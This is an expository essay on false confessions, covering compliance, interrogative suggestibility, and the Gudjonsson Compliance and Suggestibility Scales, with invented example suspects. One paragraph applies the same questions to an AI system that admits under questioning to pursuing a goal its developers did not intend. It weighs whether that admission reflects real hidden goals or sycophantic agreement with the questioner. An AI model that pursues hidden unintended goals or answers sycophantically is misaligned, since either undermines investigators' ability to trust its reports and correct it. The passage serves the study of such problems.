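# Compliance and suggestibility in false confessions, by people and by AI systems

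## Going along with an accusation and coming to believe it

A false confession is an admission to a crime that the speaker did not commit. Gudjonsson's 2021 review, *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions*, reports that about a fifth of Icelandic prisoners say they have made one, as do a third of Scottish prisoners and 13.8% of 2,726 teenagers whom police in seven European countries had questioned. These figures are rough because they rely on self-reports. Psychologists have noticed for more than a century that some false confessors know throughout that they are innocent, while others come to believe, at least for a while, that they committed the crime.

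Tom and Anna, two invented suspects, clean the same office. Someone else has emptied the cash box there. Police question them separately, and by the end of the night each has signed the same statement: "I took the money from the cash box on Friday evening."

Tom signed a statement after six hours because the officer had made it clear that nobody would go home without one. He rang his brother from the car park, said he had never touched the money, and promised to sort it out in the morning. Anna had been drinking on Friday and remembered little of the evening. The officer falsely told her that a camera had caught her at the desk, and then said that people often block out things they are ashamed of. When her sister came to collect her, Anna said she must have done it and could not understand why.

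In forensic psychology, *compliance* is a tendency to go along with a request or a claim for some immediate gain. Gudjonsson, Giostra and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility*, trace it to two main drives, eagerness to please other people and a wish to avoid conflict with them. A person can comply without inwardly agreeing. Coming to believe an account that someone else has suggested is called *private acceptance*. Anna showed private acceptance, while Tom only complied.

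*Interrogative suggestibility* is the tendency to accept what a questioner conveys through leading questions or pressure, and to change one's answers as a result. The usual definition, which Gudjonsson and Clark published in 1986, has five parts: a social encounter, a round of questioning, a suggestion, acceptance of the suggestion, and an answer that shows the acceptance. *Acquiescence*, the cruder habit of answering yes whatever the question, seems to be separate. Gudjonsson and colleagues describe a study of people whom courts had referred for assessment, in which compliance and suggestibility clustered together, while acquiescence and intelligence were largely separate from both.

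Definitions of suggestibility differ on what it means to "accept" a suggestion. In 1919 the psychologist William McDougall defined suggestion as leading someone to accept something "with conviction" and without adequate grounds, a definition reproduced in *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*. The 1986 definition dropped the conviction. This made suggestibility much easier to measure, since an examiner can count how often a person says yes to a misleading question, but it also meant that some people who only went along with the question were counted with those who believed it. Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026), in *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to...*, acknowledge that people sometimes take up misleading information without any inner conviction that it is right, and that the cause may be suggestibility, compliance or some mixture of the two.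 Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that a person who says yes to a leading question believes the answer.

### Three kinds of false confession and a quarrel about one of them

The standard classification dates from 1985, when the American psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman reviewed the literature and sorted false confessions into three kinds. Gudjonsson recounts that Hugo Münsterberg had roughly outlined the same three in 1908. A *voluntary* false confession comes without police pressure. Notorious crimes attract them, sometimes from mentally troubled people, and a person may also confess to shield somebody else. A *compliant* false confession, like Tom's, comes from someone who cannot cope with the pressure and merely agrees with the police. An *internalized* false confession, like Anna's, comes from someone whom the police have persuaded of their own guilt. Kassin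 and Wrightsman called the second and third kinds "coerced-compliant" and "coerced-internalized", but later writers have often dropped "coerced".

In *The Decision to Confess Falsely* (1997), the sociologist Richard Ofshe and the criminologist Richard Leo argue that compliant confessions are choices, even though they look irrational from outside because a few hours' relief seems a poor exchange for a prison sentence. In their account, which draws on more than 125 disputed interrogations, interrogation works by changing what the suspect thinks he is choosing between. An innocent suspect at first assumes he can be punished only if he confesses. Hours later, he believes that punishment is inevitable, that silence or denial will lead to arrest and the harshest possible penalty, and that confessing will keep the penalty small. If he also thinks the questioning will not stop until he says "I did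 it", confessing is the best option he can see, and he can do it without changing his mind about what happened.

Ofshe and Leo prefer the word *persuaded* to *internalized*, and the difference is substantive. Their persuaded confessor has become convinced that he more likely than not committed the crime, "despite possessing no memory of having done so". The process follows a regular pattern. The interrogator presents evidence, which in an innocent person's case must be mistaken or invented. The suspect believes that the evidence exists and cannot reconcile it with what he remembers. The interrogator then offers a reason for the missing memory that fits the suspect's history, such as an alcoholic blackout for a drinker, or a repressed memory. The suspect concludes something like "I probably committed this crime". Asked for details, he guesses, infers what must have happened, or repeats the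 interrogator's theory. Ofshe and Leo think that the resulting belief is tentative and seldom rises to certainty.

How far this undermines the original category depends on what "internalized" means. Anna qualifies if it means coming to believe, at least for a time, that one committed the crime, but not if it means remembering the crime. Belief comes in degrees, and "I must have done it" expresses one of them. Some people who confess falsely do form such memories and describe scenes that never took place, so the category includes both kinds of people. Gudjonsson judges that the three kinds of false confession have held up despite the criticism, and as a rough classification they have. But Ofshe and Leo are right about a distinction that matters a good deal for assessment. Anna inferred her guilt from a supposed camera recording and a theory about drink, much as a detective might infer a stranger's.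 Learning that there was no recording would remove the main support for her inference, but correcting the evidence may not be enough to dissuade someone who also has a false memory of the crime.

Ofshe and Leo also sort confessions by what the police did. They distinguish compliant confessions given because the stress became unbearable from those given in response to threats or promises, and they divide persuaded confessions by whether the interrogator added threats or promises to the routine techniques. This distinction matters to a court deciding whether to admit a statement, but it reveals little about whether the confessor believes the confession, because police can coerce a confession with or without convincing the person that it is true.

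### How a leading question gets its answer

The 1986 paper that defined interrogative suggestibility also proposed a model of it, usually called the Gudjonsson and Clark model. The model deals with single questions and answers rather than whole confessions.

Suppose the officer asks Anna, "Did you put the money in your rucksack or in your coat?" Either answer would imply that she had the money. According to the model, she is likely to go along with the question under three conditions. She is uncertain, because she remembers Friday poorly. She trusts the officer, and assumes that the police wouldn't ask about a rucksack without a reason. She also thinks she should be able to answer, since it was her evening and her rucksack. "My coat, I suppose" is then a natural reply, and psychologists call this *yielding*.

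A person may reply differently if one of the three conditions is missing. Someone who remembers the evening well notices that the question does not match the memory. Someone who distrusts the officer looks for a trick. Someone who thinks it is fine not to know says "I don't know". The three conditions make people more likely to yield, but *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* notes in setting out the model that a person can still resist when all three are present.

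The officer then puts pressure on Anna by sighing, telling her that several of her answers were wrong, and asking her to go through it all again more carefully. This negative feedback can make her yield to questions she had resisted before. It can also make her change her answers, even correct ones, in any direction, which is called *shifting*. The best-known test of suggestibility follows this sequence closely, with a short story in place of the crime.

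Several findings suggest that yielding and shifting have partly different causes. In the first study with that test, which Gudjonsson and colleagues revisit in their 2026 paper, people who were less confident in their answers yielded more, both before the criticism (a correlation of −0.29) and after it (−0.30). Shifting was not significantly related to confidence. The natural interpretation is that yielding is related to doubt about one's memory, and shifting to the social discomfort of being criticized. But correlations of that size leave most of the variation unexplained, and they cannot establish causation.

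In an experiment reported in *Reducing interrogative suggestibility*, Szpitalak and Polczyk (2020) had people write down their greatest achievements in life, then told some that they had a good memory and others that they were very independent in their judgments. Praise for memory reduced both yielding and shifting, while praise for independence reduced only shifting. This is roughly what the model predicts. People who feel independent may stand up to criticism better, but that feeling gives them no information about whether there was a rucksack in the story.

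The division is not exact. In the 2026 study of 229 adults, shifting was related to how people rated their everyday memory, so it is unlikely to be purely social. Some evidence also supports the role the model gives to trust. Gudjonsson describes an English appeal case in which a man scored as averagely suggestible before his trial and abnormally suggestible afterwards. It emerged that he had been deeply suspicious of the first examiner. Gudjonsson then studied suspicion and anger in their own right.

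Most people know whether they robbed an office last Friday, so they should not meet the model's first condition, uncertainty. This is why attacking the suspect's memory matters so much in Ofshe and Leo's account of persuasion. The interrogator has to make the suspect uncertain before the suspect's trust can have an effect. Anna was already partly uncertain because she had been drinking. People who arrive with deep doubts about their own memory, a condition that psychologists have studied as memory distrust, need less pressure.

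### Conforming to be accepted and conforming to be right

Social psychologists recognized the difference between Tom and Anna before forensic psychologists did. They had been arguing since the 1950s about why people go along with a group that is plainly wrong, and had come to see that one word was being used for two kinds of influence.

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) named the two kinds of influence. *Normative* influence leads a person to conform to what others expect, while *informational* influence leads a person to treat what others say as evidence about reality. They usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A person can say things he disbelieves because others believe them, or take an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to agree with him. The second possibility fits Anna rather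 well, since she need only think the officer has seen a recording to treat his word as evidence, whether or not she likes him or wants his approval.

Their experiment used Solomon Asch's famous task, in which a student says which of three lines matches another line. The answer is easy, but on 12 of every 18 trials the other participants all give the same wrong answer. The others' answers come from the experimenters' accomplices or, in some versions, from lights on a panel that an experimenter controls. Each student did one series with the lines in view and one from memory, and so had 24 chances to give the others' wrong answer. The table shows the average number of times that students did so.

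| Situation | Errors in the group's direction |
|---|---|
| Face to face with the others | 7.08 |
| Anonymous, behind partitions | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Face to face, after first writing down one's own answer | 1.67 |

The third row is the most surprising, because a prize for accuracy doubled the mistakes. Seven of the fifteen students in that condition mentioned, without prompting, feeling obliged to the others. The last row matters just as much to an assessor, because it suggests that most of these students could get the answer right and that the error arose between seeing the correct line and naming it. The groups were small, with 11 to 15 students in each condition whose size is clear from the paper's tables, and anonymity did not eliminate conformity. Deutsch and Gerard thought that some students had never understood that they were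 anonymous. Some of the remaining conformity may also have been informational, since agreement among three people is normally decent evidence.

They proposed that uncertainty makes people more open to both kinds of influence, and face-to-face students did make somewhat more of these errors from memory (4.08) than with the lines in front of them (3.00). A suspect under interrogation is always working from memory. Because confusion makes both compliance and persuasion more likely, evidence that a suspect was confused and unsure does not settle whether he complied or was convinced.

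Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, was more interested in how long the change lasts. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) looks back on half a century of his work, which began with schoolchildren and comic books. Seventh-graders heard a talk that went against their views and then wrote essays giving their opinion. Some were strongly encouraged to side with the speaker and promised a sure reward for doing so, while others had a freer choice. The children under pressure sided with the speaker most in their essays, but when Kelman compared questionnaires from before and after, the children with the freer choice had changed their opinions more.

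Kelman later split influence into three processes. In *compliance*, a person goes along to win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In *identification*, a person goes along because they value their relationship with whoever is influencing them. In *internalization*, a person adopts the view because it fits their own values. The scheme is useful because it predicts when the new behavior will appear. Compliant behavior appears only when someone is observing, and behavior based on identification appears only when the relationship is on the person's mind, while internalized behavior can appear without either condition.

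He tested this in the 1950s with Black college freshmen, who listened to one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as having power over rewards, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one that the speaker would supposedly see, one that kept the speaker in mind, and one with no link to the speaker. As he had predicted, the powerful speaker influenced answers only on the first questionnaire, the attractive speaker on the first two, and the credible speaker on all three.

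Tom's phone call from the car park is a small version of that design. He took back the confession as soon as the officer could no longer hear him, while Anna repeated hers to a sister who had no power over her and did not want to hear it. The test can mislead, because a person may keep up a compliant story for weeks if the threat remains or if retracting would mean admitting that he had lied, and a persuaded person may change her mind after a night's sleep.

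In Kelman's sense, an internalized belief must fit the person's values, whereas an internalized false confession usually clashes with what the person had thought about herself. Kelman added identification as a third category partly because cases such as "brainwashing" did not fit a simple choice between outward conformity and private acceptance. People in those cases had really changed their beliefs, but the new beliefs still depended heavily on outside support. Ofshe and Leo's tentative, persuaded confessor looks a lot like these people.

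### Truth, belief and the habit of giving in

Arguments about disputed confessions often confuse three questions: whether the confession is true, whether the signer believed it, and whether the signer gives in easily. Whether the sentence Tom and Anna signed is true depends on what happened to the cash box. Whether the signer believed it depends on that person's state of mind on the night of signing. Giving in easily is a disposition, which shows up over years and with many different people. Evidence on one question can bear on the others, but much more weakly than people tend to assume.

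A compliant admission can be true, so finding compliance does not establish innocence. Suppose Tom had taken the money and had signed after six hours for the reason he gave, to get out of the room. The pressure and the motive would have been the same. Ofshe and Leo included a category in their archive for coerced confessions that were true. A man may also sign to end the questioning while privately thinking the statement is false, and be wrong because he was too drunk to remember what he did.

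Sincerity is a poor guide to guilt. Anna would probably make a convincing witness against herself, because she has nothing to gain, says the same thing to her family, and feels real remorse. This is good evidence that she believes what she signed, but it is evidence of guilt only if she had some way of knowing what happened. All she has to go on is a recording that does not exist and a theory about drink. To find out whether her statement is true, one has to compare it with facts about the theft that no one could have fed to her.

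Of the three, disposition is the easiest to over-interpret because it is measured with a score. The experiments and field data in *The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions* indicate that highly suggestible people, and to a lesser extent highly compliant ones, are more vulnerable to confessing falsely. But this group tendency is not enough to explain why a particular person confessed. Many compliant people are guilty of what they admit to, and many people with ordinary scores will give in if the questioning is hard or long enough. Gudjonsson cites an average of 16.3 hours of questioning in proven American false confessions, compared with police officers' own estimates of between 1.6 and 4.21 hours for their interrogations. After 16 hours of questioning, the situation may matter more than the person's disposition.

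A suspect's disposition can also mislead us about which kind of confession he made. A suspect who tests as highly suggestible might still have signed knowing the confession was false, just so he could sleep, and someone who usually resists suggestion might come to believe a convincing lie. Knowing that Anna is suggestible makes her story more plausible, but we still need to ask what she thought when she signed, what she said afterwards and to whom, and whether any of what she confessed to ever felt like a memory.

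The same three questions arise when an AI system, under questioning, produces the sentence "I have been pursuing a goal that my developers did not intend". The sentence may be true or false. It may come from sycophancy, a general tendency to agree with whoever is asking, or it may reflect a *self-model*, meaning the system's representation of its own goals, traits and past acts, which it uses to act as well as to answer questions. And some systems may be more ready than others to admit to anything. Investigators could spend months looking for a nonexistent goal if they mistake a sycophantic answer for a discovery, or dismiss a true admission if they attribute every admission to sycophancy.

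## Measuring compliance with the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale

Suppose Tom has formally retracted his confession and a psychologist has to assess him. The police interview is over, but she can ask how he usually behaves under pressure. Gisli Gudjonsson published a questionnaire for this purpose in 1989, the *Gudjonsson Compliance Scale* (GCS). He meant it to accompany his earlier story-based test of suggestibility. A person who accepts a misleading question may only be giving in, so a separate measure of how readily the person gives in helps an assessor interpret the answer.

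According to Drake and Egan (2015), in *Investigating gender differences in the factor structure of the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale*, Gudjonsson designed the scale to find both people who might confess falsely under pressure and people whom friends or others might push into committing a crime. This may be why its statements are about parents, other people and "authority" in general, and none mentions the police.

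Gudjonsson used a questionnaire because compliance is hard to produce in a test. An examiner can observe suggestibility within an hour or so, since a misleading question about a story can influence people who have nothing at stake. Compliance depends on some immediate gain, and a psychologist has little to offer and can't make threats. She can't keep someone for six hours and say that nobody goes home without a signature. The GCS therefore asks people to describe their own habits. Gudjonsson and colleagues' 2026 paper distinguishes the suggestibility test, which records what a person does in front of the examiner, from the GCS, which records what a person reports about past behavior.

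### Twenty statements, true or false

The person marks each of 20 statements true or false, and each compliant answer earns one point, so totals run from 0 to 20. The compliant answer is "true" for 17 statements and "false" for the other three, which describe standing up to pressure or not caring much what people think. Reversing a few statements is a standard precaution against acquiescence, but three out of 20 offers little protection. Someone who ticked "true" for every statement without reading them would score 17, which is very high. An assessor should therefore look at the answer sheet as well as the total.

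Most of the statements reflect one of the two motives behind compliance. Some describe avoiding conflict, such as feeling uneasy around people in authority or finding it hard to disagree. Others describe eagerness to please, such as trying to do what people expect. When Gudjonsson first analyzed answers from 164 people, ten statements grouped together as difficulty with pressure and conflict and five as eagerness to please. The remaining five, including the three reversed ones, had no obvious common theme.

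One statement on the scale matches the definition of compliance exactly. It describes going along with people "even when I know that they are wrong", and Tom would probably mark it true. Another statement, "When I am uncertain about things I tend to accept what people tell me", matches less well. Anna might mark it true, but it describes a person who treats other people's word as evidence, which is closer to being persuaded than to giving in. Each of these answers adds one point, so the total also slightly reflects a tendency to be persuaded, which an assessor would like to separate from compliance.

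The usual measure of whether a questionnaire's items belong together is *Cronbach's alpha*, which normally runs from 0 to 1. In the original study it was 0.71, which most researchers would call adequate. But alpha rises with the number of items as well as with their agreement. If k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between any two of them, then alpha is roughly

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

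With 20 items, an average correlation of only about 0.11 between them is enough to produce an alpha of 0.71. The statements therefore cover loosely related habits, and whether someone tries to please others only weakly predicts whether they are afraid of authority. Total scores are much more consistent over time, with a correlation of 0.88 when the same people filled in the questionnaire again one to three months later. People evidently have a settled view of how compliant they are, although the correlation does not show that the view is accurate.

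The GCS is also harder to complete than the suggestibility test, because people have to understand general statements about themselves. For their 2024 study of 454 Italian schoolchildren, Gudjonsson and colleagues simplified seven of the statements and left out children with an IQ below 80, because they judged that completing the questionnaire takes a reasonable level of ability. The scale worked about as well with these 10- to 15-year-olds as with adults, with an alpha of 0.73. The IQ restriction is awkward for forensic work, since suspects with intellectual disabilities are among those whose confessions cause most concern.

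### Fear of authority, wanting to please, and how many more

Psychologists disagree about how many distinct tendencies the 20 statements measure. They study this with *factor analysis*, a statistical method for finding groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. Each group is called a *factor*, and a statement's *loading* is how strongly it is connected with that factor.

Drake and Egan gave the GCS to 441 women and 250 men, all staff or students at a British university. Gudjonsson's original grouping fitted their data badly, scoring 0.56 on an index where 0.95 is the usual standard. They started again without it and settled on three factors for the men and four for the women. The men's factors were a desire to meet expectations, difficulty coping with pressure, and obedience that Drake and Egan describe as directed at goals or rewards. The women's were fear of conflict and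 pressure, eagerness to please, coping with authority, and social acceptance.

Drake and Egan then rotated the men's results to match the women's as closely as possible and calculated how similar the factors were. A similarity value below 0.85 indicates a real difference. The three comparisons gave 0.88, 0.69 and 0.51, and they concluded that the scale may measure different aspects of compliance in men and women. If so, a score of 15 would not mean quite the same thing for a man as for a woman.

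The difference may be smaller than those figures suggest, because they depend on which of the men's factors is compared with which of the women's. The men's desire to meet expectations looks very like the women's eagerness to please, and the two statements most central to it load at 0.73 and 0.91 in both sexes. If all the factors are paired by content, the similarity recalculated from Drake and Egan's printed loadings is above 0.9 for each of the three pairs. The remaining difference is the women's fourth factor, social acceptance, which Drake and Egan say needs replication.

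The largest study since then, *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the Gudjonsson compliance scale* (Hang, Gudjonsson and colleagues, 2024), tested 8,632 students at two Chinese universities and found the same structure in both sexes. Gudjonsson's 2026 paper cites it as the recent comprehensive validation. The study replaced true-or-false answers with a five-point agreement scale, dropped two poorly fitting statements, and found three factors: difficulty coping with authority and conflict, eagerness to meet expectations, and social acceptance. Alpha for the remaining 18 statements was 0.88, and the average correlation between statements was 0.28, far above the average implied by the original alpha. The finer answer scale may explain part of the improvement.

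Some statements fell under different factors in the Chinese version. The British tradition groups avoiding confrontation with difficulty handling pressure. Among the Chinese students it was grouped with meeting expectations, perhaps because, as Hang and colleagues suggest, many Chinese people see avoiding confrontation as a way to keep relationships harmonious. Their three-factor model fitted acceptably only after they let several statements about authority overlap and let one statement count toward two factors. They did not retest anybody, so the stability of the Chinese version over time is unknown.

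One of the two dropped statements is about having taken the blame, as a child, for things one had not done. It is the closest statement in the questionnaire to a false confession, but the three factors together explained only 4% of the variation in its answers. It was also weak in the British data, with no loading above 0.22 in either sex. It may be a poor question, since it relies on distant memories and a child may take the blame out of loyalty. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who describe themselves as obedient and eager to please are the same people who confess to things they did not do.

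Courts and assessors normally use the total score, which does not depend on the number of factors. But two people can get the same total with different answers. One may be frightened of police officers but able to refuse a friend, while the reverse may be true of the other. The total doesn't show this difference, which matters when a confession is disputed.

### What a score of 15 is worth

Suppose Tom scores 15. To interpret that score, his assessor needs to know what other people score. *The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions*, the 2021 review by Otgaar and colleagues used in the previous section, collects the main published figures. They are shown here with their standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely the scores in a group are spread.

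| Group | People | Mean score | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged false confessors | 100 | 14.8 | 3.0 |
| Other forensic referrals | 104 | 10.8 | 4.6 |
| Suspects who resisted police questioning | 15 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Icelandic prisoners who reported a false confession | 62 | 10.6 | 3.1 |
| Icelandic prisoners who reported none | 298 | 9.4 | 3.4 |

Tom's score is almost exactly the average for alleged false confessors, but about one in five other forensic referrals also score 15 or more, if their scores follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. The strength of the score as evidence depends on how much more often it occurs among alleged false confessors than among the other referrals.

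The normal curve gives an estimate. A score of 15 lies 0.07 standard deviations above the mean for alleged false confessors and 0.91 above the mean for other referrals. The height of each curve at that point depends on this distance and on how widely the curve spreads:

(4.6 / 3.0) × exp((0.91² − 0.07²) / 2) ≈ 2.3

So a score of 15 is only about 2.3 times as likely in an alleged false confessor as in another forensic referral. If the assessor thought before the test that Tom had a one-in-five chance of belonging with the alleged false confessors, the score should raise that to a little over one in three.

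A higher score would not help much more. Other referrals vary so widely that a fair number of them also score very high, and on these figures no score, not even 20, is more than about three times as likely among alleged false confessors as among other referrals. Low scores are more informative, since a score of 8 would be about seven times as likely among the other referrals. These calculations treat the scores as smooth bell curves, which can be only approximately right for whole numbers between 0 and 20, but better curves would be unlikely to make a GCS score strong evidence.

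The answer also depends heavily on the comparison group. A score of 15 is about seven times as likely in an alleged false confessor as in a suspect who resisted questioning. But there were only 15 resisters, and people who held out against the police are an extreme group. Among the Icelandic prisoners, the ratio is only about 1.6. That comparison is probably fairer in one respect, because the researchers questioned a large group of prisoners rather than starting from disputed cases.

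The means in the first two rows come from Gudjonsson's *One hundred alleged false confession cases* (1990), which was meant to give clinicians figures for comparison. The 100 people were selected because they had made self-incriminating admissions to the police and then retracted them. Nobody had proved that the admissions were false. *The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions* says that the truth about what happened is unknown in field studies in general. Some of the people may have been guilty and regretted confessing. Lawyers may also have been more willing to send clients who seemed easily led to a psychologist, which alone would raise the group's average.

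The paper also reports significant differences between the two groups in intelligence, suggestibility and acquiescence. Answering "true" raises the GCS score on 17 of the 20 statements, so a tendency to say yes may have contributed to the gap in scores. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because acquiescence was largely separate from compliance in the study of court referrals described earlier.

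Tom's own score is also imprecise. If forensic referrals answer as consistently over time as the people in the original study did, the standard error of a single score is about 1.6 points (4.6 × √(1 − 0.88)), so Tom's score of 15 is compatible with a true level from about 12 to 18. A level of 12 is not far from the average for other referrals, or from the average of 11.0 among Italian children aged 10 to 12 in the study by Gudjonsson and colleagues.

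### Looking compliant on purpose

People can see what the GCS measures without any training. A defendant who wants to withdraw a confession can read a statement about giving in under pressure and work out which answer will help his case.

Hansen, Smeets and Jelicic (2010), in *Further Data on Interrogative Suggestibility and Compliance Scores Following Instructed Malingering*, tested how easily people can fake high scores. They randomly assigned 90 people to three groups. They told one group to give in to leading questions to appear suggestible, told another to comply with the examiner, and gave the third the standard instructions. Both faking groups scored far higher on the GCS than the third group. Faking affected the suggestibility test much less. One of the two faking instructions modestly raised total suggestibility, and neither affected the subscales.

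The difference makes sense because a faker only has to choose the answer that sounds weak on the GCS. On the suggestibility test, he has to notice which questions are misleading as the examiner asks them, and then realize after the criticism that changing his answers will raise his score. However, the study does not rule out faking suggestibility. With roughly 30 people in each group, it could easily have missed a small rise in the subscale scores. Its fakers also had only general instructions, whereas a defendant who had learned how the test works would know what to do at each stage. A high suggestibility score therefore deserves more trust than a high compliance score from the same defendant, but it could still be faked.

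Scores could also be too low across the board, because many people would rather not describe themselves as pushovers. In *The relationship of suggestibility and compliance with self-deception and other-deception* (2004), 237 Icelandic prisoners completed both scales and questionnaires on how far they deceived themselves and other people. Neither kind of deception correlated significantly with compliance or suggestibility, which suggests that the wish to look good does not distort scores much. The result does little to settle whether people fake vulnerability, because prisoners helping with research have no obvious reason to do so, while a defendant whose confession is the main evidence against him has a strong one.

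An assessor can reduce the problem by looking for evidence that predates the case. If Tom's brother, a former teacher and an old employer all describe a man who could never say no, a score of 15 is consistent with how he behaved before he had anything to gain from seeming compliant. The assessor needs to explain the score if they remember him as stubborn.

### A habit is not an event

Even honest answers to the GCS describe only what people think they usually do. In a further sample of 3,945 Chinese students, Hang and colleagues compared GCS scores with a second questionnaire, which asked how far people would go along with particular requests, such as a pushy salesman's. The correlation was 0.35, so the two measures shared only about 12% of their variation, although both relied on self-report. In the main samples, the GCS correlated slightly more strongly with anxiety, at about 0.41. The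 reason is uncertain. Anxious people may give in to escape an argument, or people may describe themselves as more compliant than they are after a bad few weeks. If the second explanation is right, someone who fills in the form while awaiting trial may score too high.

Results are weaker still when researchers watch what people do. In *Compliance in autism*, Chandler, Russell and Maras (2018) gave the GCS to 26 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults, then tried the "door-in-the-face" technique, which follows a large request that people tend to refuse with a smaller one. The autistic adults were more compliant on both measures, but GCS scores did not predict who went along with the request. Chandler and colleagues suggest that the situation and people's motives may explain behavior on the task better. The study is one of the few direct checks on whether people who report giving in actually do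 so, but with only 52 participants it could have missed a moderate relationship, and a polite request from a researcher is very different from a police interrogation.

An interrogation can also give a person a reason to confess that a questionnaire about habits would not reveal. *The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions* describes a Dutch mother, Kim V., whom police arrested in 2006 after someone had stabbed her two small children to death. She confessed after several long interrogations, but soon retracted the confession and said she had made it so that she could attend the children's cremation. A court acquitted her in 2007, and the prosecution appealed. If her explanation was true, her confession was compliant, because she gave in for an immediate gain. But the gain was so specific to her situation, and mattered so much, that a mother with a GCS score as low as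 5 might have done the same.

The scale has no questions about the crime, the interview or what the person believed at the time, so a high score does not prove that someone knew their confession was false. Treating it as proof would be the most serious mistake, and the scale's name invites it because "compliant" describes both a kind of person and a kind of false confession. Someone who came to believe their own false confession could also score high. A person who hates conflict may not challenge an officer's claim about a camera, and a claim that goes unchallenged for hours has more time to become convincing. The 2021 review raises a similar possibility, that highly compliant people may in some circumstances begin to confuse what they have imagined with what they remember.

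Evidence from the Icelandic prisoners supports this. Compliance was related to reporting a false confession overall, while suggestibility was related specifically to the internalized kind. Suggestibility is therefore the better clue to whether someone came to believe the accusation, which a high GCS score can't establish either way. Tom's call to his brother from the car park is much better evidence than a GCS score of what he knew when he signed.

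## Measuring suggestibility with the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale

An assessor can measure compliance by asking people how readily they give in. Asking them how often questions mislead them is not a useful measure of suggestibility, because people who have absorbed a misleading detail seldom notice. The *Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* (GSS) therefore tests suggestibility by deliberately misleading people. An examiner reads out a short story, asks leading questions about it, criticizes the answers and asks the questions again.

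Gudjonsson published two versions of the scale, the GSS 1 in 1984 and the GSS 2 in 1987. In the GSS 1 story, a woman on holiday in Spain loses her handbag in a robbery. In the GSS 2 story, a couple save a neighbor's boy from a bicycle accident. Both versions use the same procedure and scoring, so an examiner can test someone twice without repeating a story.

The examiner presents the whole session as a memory test. Hill (2011), in *Advances in Investigative and Legal Procedures*, notes that this deception raises an ethical problem. But the deception is hard to avoid, because in the experiments she reviews, people who knew in advance that some questions would be misleading resisted them much better.

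### The story and the first round of questions

The story is about 180 words long and contains 40 details, according to *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*. Reading it aloud at the pace the manual recommends takes little more than a minute. The person then repeats everything they can remember and earns a point for each correct detail. The examiner separately counts *confabulations*, which are details the person distorted or made up without any prompting.

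Most people forget a good deal of the story, and the test depends on this to make them uncertain. British adults recall an average of 21 details, according to a comparison of studies in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* (Hein, Scheuble and colleagues, 2021).

The examiner then waits about 50 minutes, usually giving other tests in the meantime. In the standard procedure, the person then recalls the story a second time, and the examiner asks 20 questions about it.

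Fifteen of the questions are leading. Ten of these invite the person to agree with something that was not in the story. *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* (Vagni, Giostra and Simione, 2024) gives the example "Did the boy's bicycle get damaged when it fell to the ground?" The other five offer a choice between two wrong answers, as in "Did John grab the boy's arm or shoulder?" The officer's question about whether Anna put the money in her rucksack or her coat had the same form. Saying yes to everything earns no points on these five questions, which limits how much acquiescence alone can raise the score.

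The remaining five questions are neutral. They ask about details that are in the story, such as the couple's names, and make the purpose of the test harder to guess.

*Yield 1* is the number of leading questions the person accepts in this round, from 0 to 15. Nobody has criticized the person yet, so Yield 1 reflects the effect of the questions alone.

### The criticism and the second round

The examiner now tells the person that they have made a number of mistakes, must go through the questions again, and should try to be more accurate. The examiner says this to everyone, even people who made no mistakes, and then repeats all 20 questions.

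The second round produces two more scores. *Yield 2* is the number of leading questions the person accepts this time. *Shift* is the number of answers, out of all 20, that clearly changed from the first round. *Total Suggestibility* is Yield 1 plus Shift, so it can reach 35.

The Shift score originally counted changed answers to only the 15 leading questions. Hill recounts that in 1987 Singh and Gudjonsson added the five neutral questions and began to count changes between "no" and "don't know". These revisions made the score slightly more consistent, but they also allow a person to score Shift points without accepting anything misleading.

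Suppose Anna accepts 6 of the test's 15 leading questions in the first round. After the criticism, she accepts four she had rejected and rejects one she had accepted. Her other answers stay the same.

| Score | How to work it out | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Yield 1 | Leading questions accepted at first | 6 |
| Yield 2 | 6 + 4 − 1 | 9 |
| Shift | 4 + 1 | 5 |
| Total | Yield 1 + Shift = 6 + 5 | 11 |

One of Anna's five changes was an improvement, because she rejected a false detail she had accepted earlier. The change still counts toward Shift and so raises her suggestibility score. This makes sense if Shift is meant to measure how easily criticism unsettles someone, but it is odd if the total is meant to measure how much misinformation a person accepts. An assessor should note the direction of each change as well as the number of changes.

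Anna's total of 11 is above average for an adult but not extreme. British adults average 7.5 on the GSS 1, with a standard deviation of 4.6, in the comparison by Hein and colleagues. If scores follow a normal curve, roughly a quarter of adults would score 11 or more. Italian schoolchildren in a 2024 study by Gudjonsson and colleagues averaged 13 on the GSS 2, so 11 would be slightly low for a 12-year-old.

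### Two other people who score 11

Ben and Carla, two more invented suspects, also have totals of 11. Ben's Yield 1 is 10 and his Shift is 1, while Carla's Yield 1 is 2 and her Shift is 9.

Ben accepted two-thirds of the leading questions before anyone had criticized him, and the criticism barely changed his answers. He seems to have been unsure of the facts and relied on the questions for what he didn't know. His recall score can help check this, because if he remembered only 8 of the 40 details, he had little to compare the questions with. Among the 321 children Vagni and colleagues tested, those who remembered less of the story tended to yield more, with a correlation of −0.31 between recall and yield.

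Carla rejected 13 of the 15 leading questions at first, so she could evidently tell that most of the suggested details were wrong. She then changed nine answers, although the examiner had told her nothing new about the story, which suggests that she gave in to pressure. Her Yield 2 score would help to show how her answers changed. It would be 11 if all nine changes were from rejecting a leading question to accepting it. It could still be 2 if she had only changed answers from "no" to "don't know", which would suggest that she lost confidence without adopting the examiner's version.

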